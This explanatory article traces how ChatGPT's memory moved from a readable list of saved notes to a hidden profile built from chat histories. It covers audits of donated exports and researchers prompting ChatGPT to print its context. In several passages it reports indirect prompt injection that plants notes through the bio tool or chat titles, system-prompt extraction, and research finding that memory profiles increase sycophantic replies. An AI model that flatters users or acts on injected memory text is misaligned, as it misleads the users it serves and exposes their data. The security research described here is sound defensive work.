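# How AI Assistants' Memory Moved from Readable Lists to Whole Chat Histories

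## How a chat assistant remembers, and what inspecting its memory means

A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a product in which a person types messages and a large language model writes the replies. The companies use "memory" to mean features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) announced the first version of ChatGPT's memory, a short list of notes that each user could read and delete. From April 2025, ChatGPT also used a profile, built from past chats, that users could not open. What a user can find out about an assistant's memory depends largely on how the company built it.

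### A fixed model and a changing text

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Talking to the model does not change them. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes the model as a stateless function, which takes in text, computes what should come next, and keeps nothing afterwards. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who said the company ran Claude 3 on tens of thousands of identical servers, all loading the same unchanging file. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most systems run on frozen models because updating weights continually is costly and complex, so anything that adapts them to a user has to come in through the input.

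Companies may, however, use conversations to train later models. OpenAI states in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that it may train on the chats and remembered information of personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The startup Engram trains models on each customer's own information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, so some of what its product remembers is stored in the weights. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude work through the model's input instead.

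That input goes into the context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. Its size is measured in tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and the larger Claude models can hold up to a million. Within one conversation, the product sends the whole exchange back to the model with every new message, so the assistant can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes earlier. A new conversation starts without that exchange, so the product has to place stored text in the new window for the assistant to "remember" anything. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives an example in which the user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the product inserts the note before the user's first message.

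Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as a model's context window fills, and a longer context takes more computation to process at every turn. So although many users' entire chat histories might fit in the window, the system still has to select what to include. Saved memories, retrieval and synthesised profiles are different ways of making that selection.

### One remark in three designs

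Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner recipe in March and adds, "I'm vegetarian." In May, the same user starts a new chat and asks for a week of meal ideas without mentioning diet.

A product with saved memories processes the remark during the March conversation. The model calls a tool, a function the product provides, and writes a short note, perhaps "The user is vegetarian", which the product keeps in a list separate from the chat. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, got ChatGPT to print its instructions for this tool, named "bio". According to those instructions, whatever the model wrote there would appear in future conversations. In May, the product puts the list into the system prompt, the text it places ahead of the user's first message, and the model writes the meal plan with the note in its context window. The user could have seen a "Memory updated" notice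 in March and could open the list at any time after that.

However, the model writes the entries in the list, and it usually decides to save them too. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the exported data of 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. They looked for wordings such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have counted a request phrased another way among the 96% they attribute to ChatGPT's own initiative, but the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for this to matter much. They also judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had told the assistant, so about one in six were not.

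With retrieval, the March remark stays in the old chat in the user's own words, and no separate note is saved. In May the model may call a search tool, and the product then searches stored conversations and copies the passages it finds into the context window (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Claude's first memory feature worked like this. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) describes one tool for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones, with no profile loaded at the start of each new chat. The user can see the search as a step in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the reply also includes citations linking to the original chats.

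The main weakness of retrieval is that something has to trigger the right search. A request for meal ideas does not mention diet, so the model may not search past chats, or its search may miss the March chat in which the user mentioned their diet. The remark then has no effect, and the user gets a chicken recipe. The user can still read the old chat, but reading it does not reveal why the assistant suggested chicken.

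A background process writes a synthesised profile of the user from many chats and rewrites it as more accumulate. OpenAI named its process "dreaming", and *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new version, uses "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should apply when it suggests meals. In an invented but typical case, the process might combine the March remark with a question about protein and three requests for lentil dishes to write "User is vegetarian and prefers quick, high-protein meals." The security researcher Johann Rehberger prompted ChatGPT to reveal this kind of text about himself. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025) reproduces it as a set of numbered statements, such as that the user lives in Seattle, most of them tagged "Confidence=high". In that version, ChatGPT added the profile to the window at the start of every chat, whatever the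 topic. How much of the profile users could see has depended on the product and the year. ChatGPT at first showed them none of it unless they used a prompt like Rehberger's, and later provided a memory summary, a page with an overview of what the assistant remembers.

Rewriting keeps a profile current. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But rewriting can also destroy provenance, the record of where a remembered item came from. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for cases in which summarising obscures a statement's source, its date or a later correction to it. Someone reading the line about high-protein meals cannot tell whether the user declared a diet or the system inferred one from the lentils. If the recipes were really for a guest, the line would not reveal the mistake.

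Companies mix these designs. ChatGPT used both a list and a profile from 2025. Claude now combines search with a set of stored topics that the user can open. An older version, which a few organisations still have, rewrites a summary every 24 hours.

### Six questions about an assistant's memory

Stored text can change how an assistant behaves without changing the model, and reading that text is one way for an overseer to notice the change. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more of this sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and attributes a substantial part of it to the step that extracts memories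 from chats.

Memory legibility is how well a person can read what an assistant remembers, trace where it came from, see when a reply draws on it, and correct or delete it. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people had an incomplete understanding of what AI systems remember and how it affects replies, and often misunderstood what deleting data does. Six questions define legibility precisely enough to compare products.

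1. Can the user read everything the product stores? An overview earns only a partial yes. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, along with some that come from sources it does not display individually.

2. Does the product show where each item came from? A full answer would give the chat, the date, and whether the user stated the thing or the system inferred it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends separating users' statements from the system's interpretations because conversational memories can contain psychological inferences.

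3. Does the product show when an item contributed to a reply? Some products attach a source label, a note under the reply that names a past chat, memory or file. A label can be accurate and still incomplete, and OpenAI warns that its own may not show every factor that shaped a response.

4. Can the user edit it? The edit also has to last. One participant in the companion study reported that the agent understood a correction immediately but "later it would forget again." *Voice Agents* points to a further difficulty, which is getting the correction through to any pending decision that already relied on the old information.

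5. Can the user delete it? By May the vegetarian remark may exist in the March chat, in a saved memory and in a profile, and removing one copy need not remove the others. The companion study's recommendation is that deletion should reach the associated summaries and retrieval stores too.

6. Can anyone verify the answers? Ordinarily a user has only the company's own screens to go by. Rehberger and Willison got round them by prompting ChatGPT to print the text in its context window, but the model sometimes made entries up. One of Rehberger's printouts listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never taken place, and he compared two accounts to guard against errors of this sort. Dash and colleagues had firmer material, the files that users obtained from OpenAI under European data-protection law and then donated. Even an export cannot prove that the company holds nothing else.

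### Readable text and readable influence

A user may be able to read every stored note without knowing which ones changed a reply.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photograph of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives, which he had not asked for. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Memory's influence is easy to guess here, since the name of the town had to come from somewhere. It would be much harder to spot if something in a profile had made advice slightly more agreeable or caused it to leave out an option.

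ChatGPT's explanation in that exchange is weak evidence, however plausible it sounds. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) investigates how models answer when asked whether they relied on a supplied document or on what they already knew. It cites earlier findings that a model's account of its computation may not reveal the actual computation.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a particular memory is more informative. *ConMem* (2026) describes a method that puts the same question to the same model under both conditions. Since two answers can differ by chance, the method assesses separately which answer is better and whether the memory played any substantive part in the difference. If it played none, the memory counts as neutral, even when one answer is clearly better. A ChatGPT user can make a cruder comparison by repeating a question in a temporary chat, which does not create or update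 memories, with the "Unpersonalized" option selected. But this removes all memories and custom instructions at once, so it cannot show the effect of a single memory, and one pair of replies is too few to rule out chance.

The company cannot settle the matter from one very common kind of record, however long, as Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. The record lists which memories a system retrieved on each occasion and whether it then succeeded, and the system always retrieves the same number, *k*. In the simplest version of the analysis, the chance of success is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each memory retrieved. If *k* = 2 and every pair of memories gives a 60% success rate, the baseline could be 40% with each memory adding 10 points, 20% with each adding 20, or 60% with the memories adding nothing. All three predict the same success rates, so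 more data cannot distinguish them. In general, adding an amount *s* to every memory's value and subtracting *ks* from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. The record can therefore reveal differences in value between memories, but not the value of any one memory. Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found no memory whose value the record determined.

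In the example, a few occasions on which the system retrieved one memory, or three, would be enough to distinguish the accounts. Behnam tested a similar remedy, which varies the number of memories retrieved and makes room for relevant ones that the system has seldom used. On a pooled version of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, this raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. These values are averages over many questions, so even a determined value does not establish how a memory affected a particular reply. The effects of individual notes are even harder to separate when the whole saved-memory list goes into every chat, because ordinary use never shows how the assistant would reply with only some of them.

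## ChatGPT's saved memories from 2024: a list users can read

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to its paid Plus plan. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or, as OpenAI put it, "let it pick up details itself". In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later asks for help with a birthday card, and ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, memory became available to all Plus users on 29 April 2024, except in Europe and Korea. On 5 September, OpenAI announced that free, Team and Enterprise accounts had it too.

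From the April launch, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice with its reply when it saved a memory, and users could hover over the notice to reach the full list. The September announcement also stated that ChatGPT "now lets you know when memories are updated", but the technology news site Thurrott (2024) had quoted the same sentence from OpenAI in its launch report, and 9to5Google had described the tag in OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI attributed the notice to feedback from the test, so people who tried memory in February presumably had to open the settings to find out what ChatGPT had saved. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports trials in which the notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory, but gives no count.

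### How the "bio" tool writes a note

Willison published the instructions for the "bio" tool the day after the test began and called the design "delightfully simple". The instructions told the model to address a message to the tool and "write whatever information you [the model] want to remember".

The text of the model's message becomes the note. The tool returns a confirmation, "model set context updated", which stays in the record of the conversation. The notes appear in the system prompt of later chats under the heading "Model Set Context". Embrace The Red shows that in May 2025 each line there had a date followed by a short sentence, such as "The user likes ice cream and cookies."

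In this format, the date is the only information about where a note came from. The note does not link to the original chat or indicate whether the user stated something or the model inferred it. To check a note, a user would have to look through their chats from around that date.

The wording that Willison quoted put no limits on what the model could save, but by 2025 there were some. Dash and colleagues cite a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which told the model not to store trivial, short-lived or overly personal details. The instructions also barred it from storing sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, unless the user explicitly asked.

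People other than the user can sometimes add notes to the list. An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page or document, and a model that reads it may then call the bio tool without the user's consent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Embrace The Red reported that it still worked against the tool in May 2025.

### Viewing, deleting and switching off

Users could view their notes in the settings, delete one, clear the whole list, or switch memory off. They could also ask ChatGPT what it remembered or tell it to forget something. OpenAI mentioned no way to reword a note directly in its announcement, so users had to correct a note by deleting it or asking ChatGPT to change it.

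While memory was off, ChatGPT neither used old notes nor wrote new ones. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, switching the feature off does not delete the old notes, so a user who wants them gone has to delete them as well.

Deleting a chat also leaves its notes in place. OpenAI said so in its first announcement, explaining that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". In the vegetarian example, the user could delete the March chat about dinner and still get meat-free suggestions in May. This matters more when someone deletes a chat about an illness or a divorce and assumes that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Deleting a note likewise leaves the chat in place, so OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete both.

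The list could also fill up, which OpenAI called "memory full". From 15 October 2025, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*, ChatGPT managed saved memories automatically for Plus and Pro users, who could also search and sort them. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, as it stood in December 2025, ChatGPT kept some memories "top of mind", depending on how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic, and displayed the others in grey. Users could override the ranking or restore an earlier version of the list by date. On the same page, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would always consider saved memories in its replies, but it is unclear whether the model still received the grey ones every time.

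OpenAI now calls this list "legacy saved memories", and users can switch back to it where the option is available. The list displayed stored text well, since users could read every note in plain language and remove any of them.

### Who chose the notes

OpenAI has often described the list as details users ask ChatGPT to save. Its help page on saved memories defines them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The December 2025 FAQ began with a similar definition, but a few sentences later it added that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that saved memories had relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip, and that the notes became outdated.

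Three audits of exported accounts can be used to check this. Dash and colleagues recruited donors through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They searched the donated files for the bio tool's confirmation messages and traced each one back to the note and the user's message just before it. Zaman and Hoque also used bio-tool records, taken from ChatGPT histories donated in February 2026 by people recruited through Clickworker, a similar site. In the blog post *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed memories from more than 1,200 donated exports.

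| Audit | People with saved memories | What one entry is | Entries | No request found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 of 80 donors, mostly in the US and Europe | One write to the list | 2,050 | 96% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | Apparently, all the notes from one conversation | 7,051 | 95.36% |
| Garimella | 766 donors in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere | One unique note | 12,112 | 99.4% |

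The three results in the table probably come from only two independent samples. Zaman and Hoque's donors are almost certainly the same people as Garimella's. Zaman and Hoque started with 1,252 donors and Garimella with "over 1,200", both found exactly 766 people with memories, and both cite the same paper, which Garimella co-wrote, for how the data were collected. Their different entry counts are consistent with this, because Zaman and Hoque describe grouping notes by conversation. If 12,112 notes were spread over 7,051 conversations, there would be 1.7 notes per conversation, close to the 1.9 that Dash and colleagues found in their own sample.

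The methods for detecting a request also differ. Dash and colleagues list only English request terms, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. They found 84 requests, from 25 people. Even if they missed another 84, users would have requested only about 8% of the memories.

To deal with this problem, Zaman and Hoque compiled request phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They also accepted phrases that were at least 80% similar letter by letter, to allow for typing errors and varied spellings. They chose that threshold after reading 200 messages. A lower one wrongly matched ordinary questions, such as whether ChatGPT remembered the news, and a higher one missed obvious typing errors. They classed 4.64% of entries as requested, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found among different people in different countries.

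Garimella's figure of 0.6% is much lower, and grouping by conversation cannot explain the whole difference. Zaman and Hoque's 4.64% is about 327 entries. Even if each contained only one requested note, requests would make up 2.7% of Garimella's 12,112 notes, over four times his figure. He used GPT-5 to label the memories and does not explain how it identified requests. If GPT-5 was given only the notes, it usually could not have identified them, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to save it. The figures of 4% and 4.64% are therefore better estimates.

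Users may not have objected to the other 95% or so. A person who writes "I'm vegetarian, so no meat recipes please" may well want ChatGPT to remember it, and someone who sees the "Memory updated" notice and leaves the note alone has perhaps accepted it. None of the audits measured how often users opened the list, how many notes they deleted, or whether they liked what they found. The audits do show that users seldom chose what went into the list, though they could read it and remove notes. OpenAI defined saved memories as things users had asked for, but that describes only about one entry in twenty.

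### What the notes contained

Garimella found that about 65% of the notes recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, for example that the user was building an app or wanted concise replies with bullet points.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, check each entry against the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It flagged personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic or social identity, in 28% of entries, and data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health, religion and political opinions, in 7%. These percentages are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. The shares are much higher when counted by person. 91% of participants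 had some personal data in their memories, and 54% had some from a protected category.

The researchers also report "psychological" content in 52% of entries, but they use the term broadly and include content that isn't intimate. They used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. One category, "desires", covers anything a person wants or prefers, including "User prefers concise answers", and it applied to 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some were certainly private, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. The labelling was more reliable than for personal data, with 93% agreement between the model and the human annotators, so any doubt about the 52% concerns how broad the definition is.

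In February 2024 OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. They do not report how many of those notes users had requested. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained specially protected data, and there were only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned such data, more than 50 of these entries would have had no detected request, though the labels are too rough for an exact count.

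Garimella found one note containing a username and password for a database, apparently from a student's homework, and another containing an access token for an analytics service. He counted 23 notes with medical records, including one that listed six drugs with most of their doses. Another note recorded missed mortgage payments and a threat of foreclosure. He classed 84 memories, 0.7% of the total, as "highly sensitive". In December 2025, OpenAI still stated in its FAQ that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unprompted. The current version of OpenAI's help page omits that sentence and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

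Garimella found that 703 memories (5.8%), from 205 of the 766 users, contained identifying information about people other than the account holder. This information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. These people can't check what is stored about them, because only the account holder can open the list.

Garimella also considered whether a person's memories could together identify them, as a home city, an employer and a wife's first name might, even if each is unremarkable alone. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of identification and 2.3% at high risk. These ratings are the model's unverified estimates, and Garimella reports no attempt to identify anyone. He calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours for less than $10, and says the results need manual checking.

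### The disputed share of health notes

Zaman and Hoque report a much larger share of health information than either of the other studies. They labelled 41% of memory entries as health disclosures, almost twice the 21% they found among the donors' chats, but the 41% is inconsistent with their own risk scores. They argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting records.

They had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, assign each entry one of seven health categories and a privacy score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the text contained no personal health data or was entirely general. The model gave that score to 5,760 of the 7,051 entries, or 82%, which leaves 1,291 that could contain personal health data. But the paper counts 2,899 health disclosures, so at least 1,608 entries must have received both a health label and a score of 1.

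The instructions are the likely cause. The seven categories include no option for "no health data", although the scoring guide refers to one. Zaman and Hoque intended the category for age, gender or occupation only for details that give context to a medical question, but the model put 1,805 entries there, 62% of all the supposed disclosures. It might easily have put a note that the user is a teacher in this category because no other fit better, then scored it 1 because it had nothing to do with health. This is a guess, because the paper does not show how labels and scores combine, but the numbers are roughly consistent with it.

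Other categories have problems too. The scoring guide assigns a 5 to both direct clinical identifiers and stigmatised conditions, but the model gave a 5 to only 96 of the 203 entries it labelled as one or the other. Two human reviewers judged the model correct in 94% of 200 sampled cases, but that result does not resolve the inconsistency in the totals.

For the chats, the share with health disclosures and the share scored as no risk add up to almost exactly 100%, so Zaman and Hoque seem to have counted only chats that scored 2 or more as disclosures. Applying the same rule to memories gives 18%, slightly less than for the chats. High and extreme scores were equally common in both, at 3.6%. These figures do not support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest health information. Dash and colleagues' results suggest an even lower share, with health data in about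 4% of notes, though they studied different people and counted each note separately.

But the concern about passing symptoms does not depend on the 41%. One note in the paper, with identifying details altered, records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. A cough usually ends, but the note is in the present tense and stays on the list until someone removes it.

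### How closely the notes followed what users wrote

The 84% that Dash and colleagues give for "directly grounded" memories is the average fraction of each memory's words that also appeared in a comparison text, so it does not mean that one memory in six was ungrounded.

The comparison text for the 84% figure included earlier notes, which ChatGPT had written itself. The average overlap was 47% with the user's triggering message alone. It rose to 63% when the researchers added the user's previous messages in the conversation, to 70% when they also added earlier notes from that conversation, and to 84% when they added notes from past conversations.

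Word overlap can understate or overstate the evidence for a note. If a user writes "I'm vegetarian" and the model saves "The user is vegetarian", only one of the note's four words appears in the message, so the overlap is 25% even though the note is accurate. If the comparison text also contains an old note, "The user is learning Spanish", the overlap rises to 100%, although the old note is unrelated to diet. Most notes begin in much the same way, so adding earlier ones would raise the overlap even if they provided no evidence.

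In their other, more useful test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," GPT-4o rated the note as weakly supported, since the user might have been asking for a friend. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the notes and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

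This test also has flaws. The judge could draw on earlier notes, so a mistake already in the list might make a new note look well founded. When the judge saw only the triggering message, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5. But some ratings were too low because the information came from an uploaded file that the judge could not see. If the ratings are about right, the notes were mostly faithful, with a minority of guesses. The 65 people had an average of 32 entries each, so about three of those would have had weak support or none, and the list did not mark which ones.

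### Catching a note as the model writes it

Both research teams propose ways to involve users earlier. Zaman and Hoque suggest a short message in the chat that shows what ChatGPT has just saved, with buttons to undo or edit it. With the existing notice, users learn that something has changed but have to open the list to find out what. Zaman and Hoque would also let users block whole subjects, so that ChatGPT could remember a preferred writing style but nothing about health.

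Dash and colleagues built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less revealing question before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" might become "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tried two versions of the tool on about 36 questions, and GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewordings to be less personal. Human reviewers found the answers just as useful in 87% to 91% of cases. These results are promising for so small a test, but the tool makes users responsible for preventing unwanted notes. It also removes details that a good answer may need, such as another medical condition.

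### What the exported records leave out

The audits counted writes to memory, which can differ from the list a user would have seen on a given day. If someone deleted a note but kept the chat, the export would presumably still contain the original write. Deleting the chat would probably remove the record of the write but leave the note on the list. The percentages therefore describe what ChatGPT saved in the conversations donors still had, and don't show how much each donor had since deleted.

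These records also contain nothing about a synthesised profile. Zaman and Hoque open their paper with OpenAI's June 2026 description of "dreaming" and refer throughout to "background memory synthesis", but they counted notes that the bio tool had written during conversations. Some donors probably had both a profile and a list when Zaman and Hoque collected the data in February 2026. They could have read and deleted every saved memory without seeing any of the profile. The method may also be hard to repeat because, as far as Zaman and Hoque can tell, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries.

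## ChatGPT's use of chat history from April 2025: a profile users could not open

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a second kind of memory. Besides its list of saved notes, ChatGPT now drew on a user's past conversations, including those from which it had saved no notes. OpenAI called this "chat history" and defined it as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life", in a post that Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reproduces.

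The feature went first to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users*. European subscribers got it on 8 May, but OpenAI's release notes specified that it was off until they enabled it in the settings. Free accounts followed from 3 June, and free users in Europe saw a prompt to switch it on. Everywhere else, people who had memory on received the new feature automatically, while those who had opted out did not. OpenAI also promised that Team, Enterprise and Edu accounts would get it within weeks of the April launch, but later that year Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* reported that the company was still working out how to give enterprise customers more memory.

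These defaults mattered because the feature applied to old conversations as well as new ones. Rehberger got ChatGPT to print his profile and published it on Embrace The Red. It covered topics from late 2023, before ChatGPT had any memory. A subscriber in the United States who had accepted a readable list in 2024 could therefore get a profile based on earlier chats without doing anything, while a subscriber in Germany had to agree first. Rehberger suspected that the feature started later in Europe because of data-protection law, but OpenAI gave no reason, and the profile was still hidden when the feature arrived there.

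Free users received what OpenAI called a "lightweight version", which offered "short term continuity across conversations", while subscribers got a version with a longer-term understanding of the user. BGR's *Everything to know about ChatGPT’s new memory upgrade for Free users* (2025) called the difference unclear. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that memory based on "dreaming", its background process for writing profiles, had been available to Plus and Pro users for some time and that it was "only now" able to offer free users a good enough version. So the free version of 2025 probably used recent chats without a long-term profile. If so, free users could at least find the source material in their own chat history.

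### Two switches

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Memory Update* (2025) reported that the settings page now had two memory checkboxes instead of one, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Users could still read the list of saved memories, but what ChatGPT had learned from past chats was "not accessible or tweakable", according to the article. They could only turn the chat history feature on or off, and it worked only if saved memories were also on.

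A saved memory stays until someone deletes it, but OpenAI says that details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is more helpful to remember. Users therefore could not count on the profile to keep a useful detail, nor could they see whether it was there. The company advises people to use a saved memory for anything they always want ChatGPT to know.

OpenAI told users of both saved memories and chat history that they were in control. "Your memories are only visible to you," Samir Ahmed, who led its personalization team, told Axios. But subscribers with a profile could not see it themselves. Ahmed said users could delete a memory in the settings, delete the associated chat, or tell ChatGPT what to remember. The settings showed only saved memories. The other two remedies might have changed the profile, but users had no page where they could check.

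OpenAI suggested that users ask ChatGPT what it remembered. Search Engine Journal's reporter asked for a description of himself based on all his chats and found the answer accurate, including a mention of brewing coffee, which he had not discussed in months. But the model generates such an answer on the spot and can omit details, soften them or guess, so even an accurate description does not show the user the stored text.

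Switching the feature off was more dependable. According to OpenAI's current help page, this schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but does not delete the chats themselves. A user who suspected that one statement in the profile was false could remove it this way only by also losing everything else ChatGPT had remembered from their chats.

### What the printed profile contained

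Willison and Rehberger both expected ChatGPT to search past chats. Rehberger tried three times to ask it about very specific one-off conversations from a year or so earlier, and it did not know about any of them. The text he recovered was enough to explain the personalisation without a search tool, although the failures could also mean that one existed and worked badly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could more reliably find details from subscribers' past chats on request, and would show the chat it had used as a source.

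Rehberger worked mainly with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and GPT-4o seemed to behave the same way. He compared his main account with a second one he had hardly used until three or four weeks earlier. He found five more blocks of text in the system prompt, below the notes the bio tool had saved.

| Block | Contents | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Response preferences | How the user supposedly likes ChatGPT to answer, with the behaviour behind each inference | 15 entries in the main account |
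| Topic highlights | Paragraphs about subjects the user had discussed, with approximate dates | 8 in the main account, none in the second |
| User insights | Statements about the person, such as name, work and city | 14 in the main account, "Nothing yet." in the second |
| Recent conversations | The time, a title of a few words and the user's messages | About 40 chats |
| Usage metadata | Details of the account, the device and recent activity | Usually 17 items in a browser, 12 in the Mac app |

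The first three blocks form the synthesised profile. A typical response preference recorded that Rehberger liked structured output, such as code blocks, and cited his explicit requests for it in multiple interactions. This was more explanation than a saved note offered, but the entry did not identify any of the interactions. Another entry under the same heading described his habit of running multi-step security tests on AI systems. Such testing is his job, and not obviously a preference about answers. Every entry he saw with a confidence tag was marked "high", so the tag did not distinguish what he had stated from what the system had inferred.

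The block of recent conversations contained everything the user had typed in those chats but none of ChatGPT's replies. It showed that Rehberger had asked about the weather in Seattle and then in Portland, but not what ChatGPT had answered. He suspected that including the replies would take up too much space and increase the risk from hallucinations and prompt injection. He still found that an attacker could, with some trickery, insert a very limited prompt injection through a chat's short title.

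A user who starts five chats a day would fill the block of forty in eight days. In the vegetarian example, the remark from March would have dropped out long before May, so it could affect the meal plan only if the background process had written it into the profile or ChatGPT had saved it as a note. As Rehberger pointed out, this is compatible with OpenAI's statement that chat history had no storage limit, because the profile could draw on any number of conversations while the block of recent ones stayed short.

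Little of the metadata was anything a user would think to tell an assistant. It included account age, subscription plan, average message length, the share of past conversations with each model, local hour, country, screen size and whether the user had dark mode on. It also included the line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to websites. Users can change that line, and Rehberger joked about replacing somebody's with an instruction to talk like a pirate. His point was that text from unexpected places entered the prompt and might influence the replies.

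Khemani's later account (2026) broadly agrees with Rehberger's. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* describes his year of reverse engineering the memory of ChatGPT and other assistants. His own ChatGPT profile had 16 sections and took up almost 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. He found that ChatGPT included the profile in each new conversation and refreshed it every few days. Rehberger had been unable to work out how often it was updated.

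### Whether to believe the printouts

All of this evidence comes from asking a model to print its own input, and Rehberger found mistakes in its output. The model sometimes listed items from the profile as saved notes. It also invented "memory-wipe events", which Rehberger attributed to recent chats about memory in its context window. The model had apparently inferred from those chats that someone had wiped his notes. His counts also differ slightly, with 12 user insights in an overview from 30 April and 14 in the detailed listing, although the profile may have changed in between.

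Still, the model is unlikely to have made up the whole text. It printed "Nothing yet." for the little-used account, where a model inventing a profile would probably have invented some facts. Willison then obtained a similar text from his own account. His request named the headings, so the fact that they match is weak evidence, but the two texts also share details that his request did not contain. Both include the obscure model name "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116", with 10% of past conversations in one and 9% in the other, and the same sentence about the user not having indicated what they prefer to be called.

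An apparent error in Willison's printout may be evidence that the printout is genuine. According to his metadata, he had been active on two days in the last one day and on eight days in the last seven. Software could produce these figures by counting every calendar date that a rolling period touches, because 24 hours usually touch two dates and seven 24-hour periods usually touch eight. A model making up plausible statistics would have been more likely to avoid such figures.

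OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that in April 2025 it had introduced a background process that curated memories from chat history. It did not publish the format, so the printouts are still the only evidence for the names and sizes of the blocks. The model may have left things out of a printout, and a printout cannot show what OpenAI stored elsewhere. The metadata summarised topics with labels such as "argument_or_summary_generation", and Rehberger inferred from these that OpenAI ran a classifier over every chat. The labels for individual chats did not appear in the text.

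A faithful printout of the profile can also contain false statements. Khemani's profile recorded trips to Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025, but he has never been to Turkey. He had asked ChatGPT to help him choose between the two countries, then settled on Thailand in person with his partner. The background process had no access to that conversation. It recorded a trip he had only considered as one he had taken, and did not prompt him to resolve the overlapping dates. If this had been a saved memory, Khemani could have found and deleted it in the settings. He discovered the error only because he knew how to make ChatGPT reveal the profile, which sometimes took several attempts.

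### Pelicans, a photograph and nine bad messages

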